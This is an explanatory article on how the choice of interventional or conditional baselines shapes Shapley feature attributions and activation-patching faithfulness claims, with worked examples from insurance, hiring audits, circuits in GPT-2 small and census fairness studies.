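# Interventional and Conditional Baselines for Faithfulness Claims about Model Internals

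## Why a claim about a model's mechanism depends on what replaces the removed part

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in it and follow every multiplication, but that record does little to explain why the network gave one answer and not another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as finding algorithms that people can understand and that are still "faithful simplifications" of the low-level arithmetic.

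Researchers usually test a claim about what one part of a network does by removing that part, running the network again and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Work on *feature attribution*, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the model's inputs, applies the same method to those inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with a case where it is absent and everything else is the same.

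A model that predicts from five inputs is a function of five numbers and is undefined for four. Likewise, each layer inside a network needs a full set of numbers from the layers before it. To remove a feature or component, a researcher must therefore put some value, or distribution of values, in its place. This replacement is called the *baseline*. The measured effect of removing a part is always the effect of replacing it with a particular baseline.

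### Removing an input

Covert and colleagues show that 26 published explanation methods all work by removing features, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects of many removals. Some methods set a removed feature to zero or to a default such as grey pixels, some draw a substitute from a generative model, some average over many substitutes, and some train a new model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues also require that the result of a removal not depend on the feature's original value. Blurring part of an image fails this requirement because a large object such as a mountain is still visible afterwards.

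The framework can be used to explain a hidden layer or any other node in the computation, as well as a model's final output. It works for any function that can handle missing inputs. Because the later layers of a network are a function of what the earlier layers produce, an argument about inputs may also apply to internal parts.

The most common summary is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the features are the players. How much a feature adds depends on which others are already in play, so the Shapley value takes the average over every order in which the features can be added:

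$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the features, $S_R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The credits add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Two features that always add the same amount get equal credit, and a feature that never adds anything to $v$ gets zero.

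These guarantees concern $v$, and the formula takes $v$ as given. The rule that supplies it is the *value function*, and as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out, there are two main ways to build one from a model. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the case to explain, $x_S$ for the values that the researcher keeps, and $X_{rest}$ for the features that need a stand-in. The *interventional* baseline draws the stand-ins without regard to the kept values:

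$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{rest})]$$

The *conditional* baseline draws them only from cases that agree with the kept values:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

$E$ means the average over the draws. The Shapley literature also calls the first baseline marginal or off-manifold, and the second observational or on-manifold.

An invented car insurer illustrates the difference. Its model sets the annual premium at 1,300 euros, minus 5 for each year of the driver's age and 15 for each year of driving experience. Half of its customers are 20 years old with 2 years of experience, and the other half are 50 with 32 years. The young drivers pay 1,170 euros and the older ones 570, for an average of 870. A 20-year-old asks why their premium is 300 euros above average.

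Suppose the analyst keeps the driver's age, 20, and removes the years of driving experience. The interventional baseline draws the experience from the whole customer list. Half of the draws give 2 years and a premium of 1,170, and the other half give 32 years and a premium of 720, so the average is 945. But no 20-year-old can have 32 years of driving experience. The conditional baseline draws the experience only from other 20-year-olds, who all have 2 years, so the answer is 1,170.

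| Features the model has | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 870 | 870 |
| Age (20) | 945 | 1,170 |
| Experience (2 years) | 1,095 | 1,170 |
| Both | 1,170 | 1,170 |

With two features, the Shapley formula averages over two orders. Of the 300 euros, the interventional baseline credits 75 to age and 225 to experience, while the conditional baseline credits 150 to each. Both use the same model, customer and formula. The interventional credits follow the model's coefficients. Chen and colleagues note that for any linear model, each credit equals the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For age, this is −5 × (20 − 35). The conditional credits also reflect the customer list, in which either feature can be inferred from the other.

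The impossible driver lies off the *manifold*, the region of inputs that arise naturally. An internal state is off-manifold if its pattern of activity does not arise on the distribution under study. An interventional baseline breaks the link between the kept features and the removed ones, but it leaves the removed features linked to each other. If the insurer's model also used the number of past claims, and the analyst removed claims and experience together, each draw would take both values from the same customer.

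### Removing an internal component

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total kept at each token position. In each layer, attention heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLPs are small networks that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the classic experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

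The numbers that a component produces on a given text are its activation. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model. In full, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".
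2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations (the clean run).
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output (the corrupted run).
4. Pick the site to patch, for example the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the site with its saved clean activation. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value (the patched run).
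6. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", and repeat for other sites.

The usual yardstick for the last step is the *logit difference* (LD), the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

If the clean run gives a difference of 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 1, the effect is 5/8, or about 0.63. The logit difference suits transformers because components add to the residual stream, which makes their contributions to the logit difference roughly additive, and because anything that raises both city names equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, because the corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", a patch that merely damages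 the model may lower the logit for "Rome" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris".

Researchers also run the experiment in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions support different claims. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether the original was necessary. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does not break it.

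The choice of the second prompt matters at least as much, because a patch can trace only what differs between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. A component that treats the Colosseum and the Louvre alike will show no effect in the second experiment, even if the model depends on it heavily. The claim that an MLP does not matter is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies what replaced its activations.

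The technique is still in regular use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers during training), uses the preferred answer to a question for the clean run and the rejected answer for the corrupted run. Its documentation warns that patching can push activations out of distribution, especially when the replacement is zero.

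### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time yields a list of parts that seem to matter. Researchers make a larger claim when they say that a set of components and connections, called a *circuit*, carries out a given behaviour. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they estimate it by replacing everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with the full model.

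The best-known case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. If a sentence opens with Mary and John going to a shop and continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences the model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averages 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Their score for faithfulness is

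$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit once they have replaced the other heads. The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

That 87% applies to one baseline, in which Wang and colleagues replaced each removed head's activation with its average over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a certain position holds a name, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. They chose not to average over the original task sentences because every one of those repeats a name, so the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which would have helped the circuit. The score therefore measures how well 26 heads perform when the other heads supply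 grammar but no information that a name has occurred twice. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude more generally that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, the way the researcher removes the rest of the model.

A circuit can also score well when the account of its mechanism is wrong. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which measures whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same further heads are removed from both. By searching for the most damaging removals, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original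 logit difference of 3.56. Taken alone, similar outputs under one baseline are fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### What "interventional" means in each literature

The word "interventional" goes back to computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator*. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) defines do(x) as deleting the function that normally sets a variable, replacing it with the constant x, and leaving the rest of the causal model unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that setting a variable this way is fundamentally different from conditioning on an observation. An insurer who observes that a customer is 20 can infer that the customer has little driving experience, but an insurer who types 20 into the age box of a form learns nothing about experience and leaves the experience box unchanged.

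Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this operator to interpret the first of the two value functions. If the analyst sets the kept inputs with do and draws the remaining inputs from their usual joint distribution, the expected output equals the interventional $v(S)$. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered on the form, and the intervention changes only those numbers. The calculation therefore does not depend on whether age causes experience in the real world.

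In a patching experiment the operator acts on the other side. Miller and colleagues write the removal of everything outside a circuit $C$ as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

where $a$ is an activation outside the circuit and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. Here do sets the removed components, while the kept ones go on computing. The notation is silent on where $\tilde{a}$ comes from. It may be zero, an average, an activation from an unrelated text, or an activation that the researcher selected to fit the kept ones, and the experiment is an intervention in Pearl's sense every time. A researcher who adopts a conditional baseline for a component still has to install it with do.

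To call a patching experiment "interventional" therefore says nothing about its baseline. The open question for internal components is which distribution supplies $\tilde{a}$: one that ignores the kept activations, or one that contains only values consistent with them. Ordinary patching sits awkwardly between the two. The prompts share most of their words, which matches part of the context, but the standard procedure includes no check that any single text would produce the patched activation together with the kept ones. A mixture that no text produces would be the internal counterpart of the 20-year-old with 32 years at the wheel. (Geiger and colleagues add a further usage. For them an "interventional" is a noun, an operation that turns a model's old mechanisms into new ones, and it has no bearing on the choice of distribution.)

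Attribution researchers disagree about that choice. Janzing and colleagues hold that the interventional baseline is the right way to define dropping a feature. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional baseline. Chen and colleagues hold that neither is right in general and the choice depends on whether the claim is about the model or the data behind it.

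## The case for interventional baselines in feature attribution

The dispute grew out of SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory defined a missing feature by the conditional baseline. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so part of the software treated the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional baseline. Other researchers then tried to match the theory more closely by estimating the conditional distribution better. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019 that this was a mistake, because the supposed approximation was the right quantity and the theory was wrong. The part of SHAP that handles decision trees has since changed in line with their argument.

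### Telling correlated inputs apart

Janzing and colleagues credit most of their ideas to an earlier paper on auditing, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016). It describes a moving company that uses a program to help it hire. The program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so an auditor cannot tell from correlations which one the program uses. The difference matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

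The auditor in Datta and colleagues' example runs an experiment instead. The program approves 20% of the women. When the auditor replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. Replacing their lifting ability with random values raises women's hiring by 20%, so the auditor concludes that the program relies on lifting ability. The auditor can separate the effects of the two inputs because each random value comes from the whole pool of applicants, regardless of what else is on the form. When Datta and colleagues replace several inputs at once, they draw the new values jointly and use the Shapley value to divide the combined effect among the inputs.

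The method can also show that a program does use a sensitive input. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on survey data to predict whether a person had a history of arrests. It predicted an arrest history for one man with no record of drug use or smoking, and race, age and gender influenced that prediction most. The random draws had broken the link between race and everything correlated with it, so the researchers could conclude that the classifier was using race itself.

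### An unused input that gets credit

Janzing and colleagues make the contrast exact with a model so small that nobody can dispute what it does. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The two baselines then differ in only one row.

| Inputs the model has | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
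|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | $x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Under the conditional baseline, anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$. Adding $x_2$ first therefore moves the expected output from 1/2 to $x_2$, while adding it second changes nothing. The average over the two orders is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

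since $x_2 = x_1$. The unused input gets a credit of 1/4 when both inputs are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The same sum for $x_1$ gives the same result, so the credits do not distinguish the input that the model returns from the one that it ignores. Under the interventional baseline, adding $x_2$ changes nothing in either order. Its credit is zero, and $x_1$ gets the full $x_1 - 1/2$.

The conditional result violates the *dummy property*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. The property requires that such a feature get zero credit. (Janzing and colleagues call it sensitivity.)

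This does not contradict Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The axiom holds in both columns of the table, but it applies to the game $v$, while the dummy property is a requirement on the model $f$. In the conditional column, $v$ changes when $x_2$ joins, so $x_2$ contributes to the game even though $f$ does not depend on it. Lundberg and Lee cited Shapley's uniqueness theorem in support of their method, but the theorem does not specify how to build $v$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also notes that the zero-credit guarantee holds only for the interventional variant.

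Even then, the guarantee is only that an unused feature gets zero credit. A feature with zero credit may still be in use, as *Null importance* (2026) points out for Shapley's axiom. In a linear model, for example, any feature whose value equals its mean gets zero interventional credit, however large its coefficient.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a linear model fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each. The model used only three features: body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional baseline also gave credit to the other seven. This result is weaker evidence than the two-input example, because part of it comes from how they estimated the conditional distribution. They averaged over patients who matched the kept values exactly, and with continuous measurements the only match may be the patient under study.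 If every value in a patient's record is unique, all ten features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches changes the credits, and they found no clear rule for how close a match should be.

The conditional baseline can also give the wrong sign to a feature that the model does use. Another of their examples has the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output. Yet $y$ gets a credit of about −7.9 in the case (1, 1) and about +16.1 in the case (1, 0), because $y = 0$ occurs only together with $x = 1$, which is worth 100. The interventional credits are +0.33 and −0.67. (They also report that conditional credits fail to add up when two models are summed. That example depends on treating each model as having a single feature. If the set of features stays fixed, conditional credits do add up.)

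Conditional credits also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the credits of all the others, although the model's output is the same for every case in the data. In Janzing and colleagues' example, $x_1$ would get a credit of 1/2 if it were the only input and equal to 1. Adding one unused copy reduces that to 1/4, and adding nine reduces it to 1/20. Two auditors of the same program could therefore report very different figures because one of them included more copied features.

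Sundararajan and Najmi propose replacing missing features with their values in one fixed reference case. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies the dummy property and four other conditions: linearity, symmetry, invariance to units, and a rule that a feature's credit cannot fall when its value rises if the model's output increases with that feature. Averaging the method over reference cases drawn from the data gives the interventional baseline, which keeps the dummy property. They also prove that the interventional and conditional baselines coincide when features are independent, so the dispute concerns only correlated features.

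### The causal argument and its premises

A defender of the conditional baseline could accept all these examples and reject the dummy property as a requirement. Janzing and colleagues have a further argument, which derives the interventional baseline from what it means to ask how an algorithm's inputs affect its output. It rests on five premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. The thing to explain is the number that the program returns, such as a quoted premium. It is not the fact in the world that the number predicts, such as future accidents.
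2. The program's inputs are distinct from the features of the person or object they describe. An input normally copies a true feature, but someone could enter a different value.
3. The inputs do not cause one another inside the program, so changing one leaves the others as they were.
4. To drop a feature is to leave its input alone while setting the kept inputs. The dropped input goes on varying as it does in the population.
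5. The program's output on a combination of inputs that never occurs is still evidence about how the program works.

The interventional baseline then follows in one step. Setting the kept inputs to $x_S$ cuts their links to the true features and changes nothing else, so the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution:

$$P(X_{rest} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_{rest})$$

The interventional $v(S)$ is the program's average output over that distribution. If the analyst only observed the kept values, the change in the expected output would also include the influence of everything correlated with them.

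A rival method shows how much depends on the second premise. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also use Pearl's do-operator, but they decline to separate the inputs from the features in the world. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature and ignores the season:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2, \qquad E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1$$

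Here $x_1$ is the season and $x_2$ the temperature, both measured from their averages. In the world, changing the season changes the temperature, so intervening on the season changes the prediction. Their method gives the season a credit of $\alpha\beta x_1/2$, while the interventional baseline gives it zero. Heskes and colleagues regard the zero as a defect because it leads to the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

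The do-operator therefore leads to the interventional baseline only if the intervention acts on the program's inputs. A developer who wants to know which columns of a table the program reads needs that intervention, and a non-zero credit for the season would mislead them. A rental company that wants to understand its demand may find the answer of Heskes and colleagues more useful, but the company's question conflicts with the first premise.

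Later surveys mostly recommend the interventional baseline for the questions a developer would ask. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends it for debugging because it shows whether a model depends on BMI or on weight when the two are correlated, and adds that it is much easier to compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it the natural choice for debugging and discovering mechanisms, assuming the features can be changed independently.

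The fifth premise is the most open to challenge. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about feature combinations absent from its training data, so its output on them may be irrelevant to an ordinary case.

Janzing and colleagues also computed both kinds of credit for linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the interventional credits were closer to it. But the interventional baseline yields this same quantity for any linear model. The experiments therefore show how far the conditional credits can depart from the interventional ones, but not which kind is right.

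### Misleading credits about the data

Supporters of the conditional baseline often value it as a description of the data, for which the workings of the program matter less. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that it can mislead there too. In their example a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The reading is

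$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average), $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has no connection with what they eat that morning. Taken alone, the size of the breakfast says nothing about diabetes.

Once the doctor knows the glucose reading, the size of the patient's breakfast becomes strong evidence about diabetes. By Martin and Haufe's formula, a patient with a reading of 125 has a 96% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, but less than a 0.01% chance after one with 100 units. The large breakfast already explains the high reading. The Shapley value averages over the cases where glucose is known and unknown, so a large breakfast ends up with negative credit. A reader could take this to mean that a single rich breakfast protects against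 diabetes. Statisticians call the effect *collider bias*. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes affect it separately, and knowing its value makes each cause informative about the other.

Martin and Haufe compute credits for the diagnosis $Y$ itself rather than a model's output, using $v(S) = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. The result still applies to the conditional baseline, because a model that predicted $Y$ as well as the inputs allow would have the same conditional $v(S)$. In a second, synthetic dataset, people with a high BMI had diabetes more often, but the conditional credits for a high BMI were negative.

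Their remedy, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), observes the feature under study but sets the other known features by intervention:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)]$$

If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, and the credit for breakfast falls to zero. Knowing about breakfast now adds to the credit for glucose instead, because it helps a doctor interpret the reading. The method requires a causal graph of how the data arose, which analysts often lack, and two fitted models for every feature and every set of known features.

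The example weakens the case that the conditional baseline describes the data, but it supports Janzing and colleagues less than it may seem to. A good diabetes classifier would subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading. An interventional baseline for that classifier would therefore also assign negative credit to a large breakfast, which would be accurate about the classifier but just as misleading about diabetes.

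### What a zero can hide

Critics of the interventional baseline point out that a program can depend on a feature it never receives. In redlining, the classic case, a lender uses the applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If race is a listed feature but the program ignores it, race gets exactly zero interventional credit, even though the decisions may correlate closely with race. Kumar and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate. They cite Adler and co-authors, who hold that the information in a feature includes whatever the other features reveal about it, and Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the function. Chen and colleagues accept that conditional values can expose this hidden dependence, but note that simpler checks for correlation can too.

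Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on two datasets, one about income and one about arrests, with and without gender as an input. Removing gender brought its interventional influence to exactly zero in all eight comparisons but hardly changed the association between gender and the classifiers' decisions. For logistic regression on the income data, the correlation went from 0.218 to 0.215. A measure of the disparity between men and women rose in four comparisons and fell in the other four. Datta and colleagues present these figures as proof that measures of association cannot identify the inputs a classifier uses. The figures are equally good proof that zero influence does not make a classifier's decisions independent of gender, and Datta and colleagues themselves say that withholding a protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination.

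The conditional baseline would give gender some credit in these cases, but that credit depends only on the model's outputs for cases that occur. A hiring program that read gender and one that read a perfect stand-in for gender would therefore have identical conditional credits, even though the moving company's auditor needs to tell them apart.

Datta and colleagues look for stand-ins by measuring a different outcome. They replace each input at random and record how much the gap between men's and women's approval rates changes. In their income classifier, marital status had the most influence on that gap, ahead of sex. An interventional baseline can therefore find the input through which a disparity arises, if the auditor already suspects a disparity between those groups and has recorded who belongs to which.

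## The case for conditional baselines in feature attribution

The causal argument for the interventional baseline assumes that a program's output on impossible combinations of inputs is evidence about how the program works. This assumption seems safe for a tariff written by an insurer, but less safe for a model trained on examples.

### What models do with impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examine permutation importance, which predates SHAP. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases in the dataset and records how much the model's error grows. The shuffled values don't depend on the other features, so this is an interventional baseline. If a model includes both gender and pregnancy, the analyst will be testing it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

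Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features, five with a weight of 1 and the others with weights from 0 to 1.5. With independent features, linear regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks all ranked the features correctly. They then gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. The linear regressions still ranked them correctly, but the forests and networks put the correlated pair above the three other features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

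A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ closely follows $x_1$, so the data lie along a diagonal. Each decision tree in the forest cuts the plane into rectangles and predicts the average outcome in each. No data lie in the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so a rectangle covering it must extend far enough to include some, which may be cases where both features are high or cases where both are low. The forest's predictions in that corner therefore vary with $x_2$, even though the outcome does not depend on it. Neural networks have a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data disagreed more the farther a point was from the diagonal.

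Hooker and Mentch judge importance scores against the process that generated the data. By that standard, the score for $x_2$ is wrong, although it accurately describes the forest, whose predictions do depend on $x_2$ in the empty corner. A defender of the interventional baseline can therefore accept the experiment and reply that it revealed a real defect in the model. But no real case falls in that corner, so the defect may not affect any prediction that someone wants explained.

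How much this matters depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP values for a regression with interaction terms, fitted to Boston house prices. The average price in the data is about 22.5. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate was credited with 448, and the calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000. For a random forest and a neural network on the same data, Borgonovo and colleagues found little impact overall, though shuffling gave one of the network's main features about four times the importance it had under realistic replacements.

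Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, constructed a case where the impossible inputs make the explanation wrong. Each of their data points has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five readings take the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. The interventional credits failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional credits failed far less often. The interventional baseline mixes readings from different points, which creates new outliers of the kind the model was trained to detect.

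### The value function as a best guess

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a different argument for the conditional baseline. They treat $v(S)$ as a prediction of the model's output by someone who knows only the features in $S$. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. In the example of the invented car insurer, someone who knows only that a customer is 20 should guess a premium of 1,170 euros, rather than the interventional figure of 945, because every 20-year-old pays 1,170.

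Aas and colleagues took Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP package, and replaced its assumption that features are independent. They tried four ways of estimating the conditional distribution:

- fitting a multivariate normal distribution to all the features;
- fitting a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and borrows only the pattern of dependence from the normal;
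- reusing the training cases, with more weight on those whose values are close to the kept ones;
- using the weighted cases when the analyst keeps up to three features, and one of the fitted distributions when the analyst keeps more.

In a simulation with ten skewed features, the combined approach reduced the average error in the credits from 1.182 to 0.199, measured as distance from the true conditional Shapley values. This shows that the new methods come closer to the conditional values, but it doesn't test whether those values are the right target. Janzing and colleagues' tests on linear models, which use the interventional credits as the target, have the same weakness.

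The choice of baseline can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method was the group that lowered it most under the original Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true conditional values for real customers, so Aas and colleagues rely on the simulations as their reason to trust their answer.

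### One set of predictions, many formulas

Frye and colleagues' main argument does not depend on models behaving badly away from the data. It would apply to a perfectly well-behaved formula, and it goes as follows:

1. Real features constrain one another. If $d$ hidden factors produce $n$ features with negligible noise, the features satisfy $n-d$ equations.
2. Each equation can take the form $\Psi(x) = 0$, where $\Psi$ is zero for every real case and generally not zero elsewhere.
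3. Adding a multiple of $\Psi$ to any of the model's inputs changes the formula but leaves the output the same for every real case.
4. The interventional baseline evaluates the model on mixtures for which $\Psi$ is not zero. Its credits therefore depend on which of these formulas the model uses.
5. The conditional baseline evaluates the model only on real cases, so its credits are the same for all the formulas.

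The car insurer's customers satisfy one such equation, age − experience − 18 = 0, because each has been driving since the age of 18. For each existing customer, the four formulas in the table give the same premium. The table also shows each formula's credits for the 20-year-old whose premium is 300 euros above average.

| Formula for the premium | Interventional credits (age, experience) | Conditional credits (age, experience) | Premium for a 50-year-old with 2 years' experience |
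|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 − 5 × age − 15 × experience | 75, 225 | 150, 150 | 1,020 |
| 1,210 − 20 × experience | 0, 300 | 150, 150 | 1,170 |
| 1,570 − 20 × age | 300, 0 | 150, 150 | 570 |
| 850 + 20 × age − 40 × experience | −300, 600 | 150, 150 | 1,770 |

The insurer could add other multiples of the equation to obtain any two interventional credits that sum to 300, without changing any customer's bill.

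Real features rarely obey exact equations, and two trained models rarely agree on every case. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, extend the argument to models that agree approximately. They prove that two models' conditional Shapley values can differ, on average over the data, by no more than the models' predictions do:

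$$\lVert \phi^{cond}(f_1) - \phi^{cond}(f_2) \rVert \le \lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert$$

Both sides are root-mean-square distances over the real distribution of cases. No such bound holds in general for interventional values, which can lie far apart when the predictions are almost identical. In one of their examples, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are nearly equal, and the models have the form

$$f_\alpha = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3$$

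with $\alpha$ anywhere from 0 to 1. All these models make nearly the same predictions. The interventional credit for $x_2$ is $(1-\alpha)x_2$, so it shrinks to nothing as $\alpha$ approaches 1, while the conditional credit stays close to $x_2$ throughout.

This is a practical problem for an organisation that retrains its models regularly. Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at Discover Financial Services, an American lender, and US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. If a retrained model shifts weight from one of two correlated features to the other, an applicant with the same record and nearly the same score could receive a different reason for refusal.

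### Taking sex out of the formula

The same algebra allows a developer to remove a sensitive feature from a model without changing what the model does. Suppose $x_1$ is gender and the other features determine it through some equation $x_1 = g(x_2, \ldots, x_n)$. Substituting $g$ for gender gives a new model:

$$\tilde f(x_2, \ldots, x_n) = f\big(g(x_2, \ldots, x_n),\, x_2, \ldots, x_n\big)$$

Gender no longer appears in the formula for $\tilde f$, so its interventional credit is zero. But $\tilde f$ gives every real man and woman the same output as $f$, so the conditional credit for gender is the same in both models.

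Frye and colleagues tested an approximate version of this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US Census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and it reached 85% accuracy. They then trained it for another 200 passes through the data with an extra penalty, proportional to

$$\big|f(x \mid do(sex=1)) - f(x \mid do(sex=0))\big|$$

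This is the change in the network's output when someone switches only the entry for sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The interventional value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. Developers could use such fine-tuning to deceive an auditor.

Frye and colleagues conclude that two models that behave the same on the data have the same gender bias, and that the interventional baseline hides this bias by giving gender zero attribution. They are right if bias means a difference in how the model treats the men and women who actually apply. A regulator who relied on the zero attribution would have approved a model that makes almost all the same decisions as the original.

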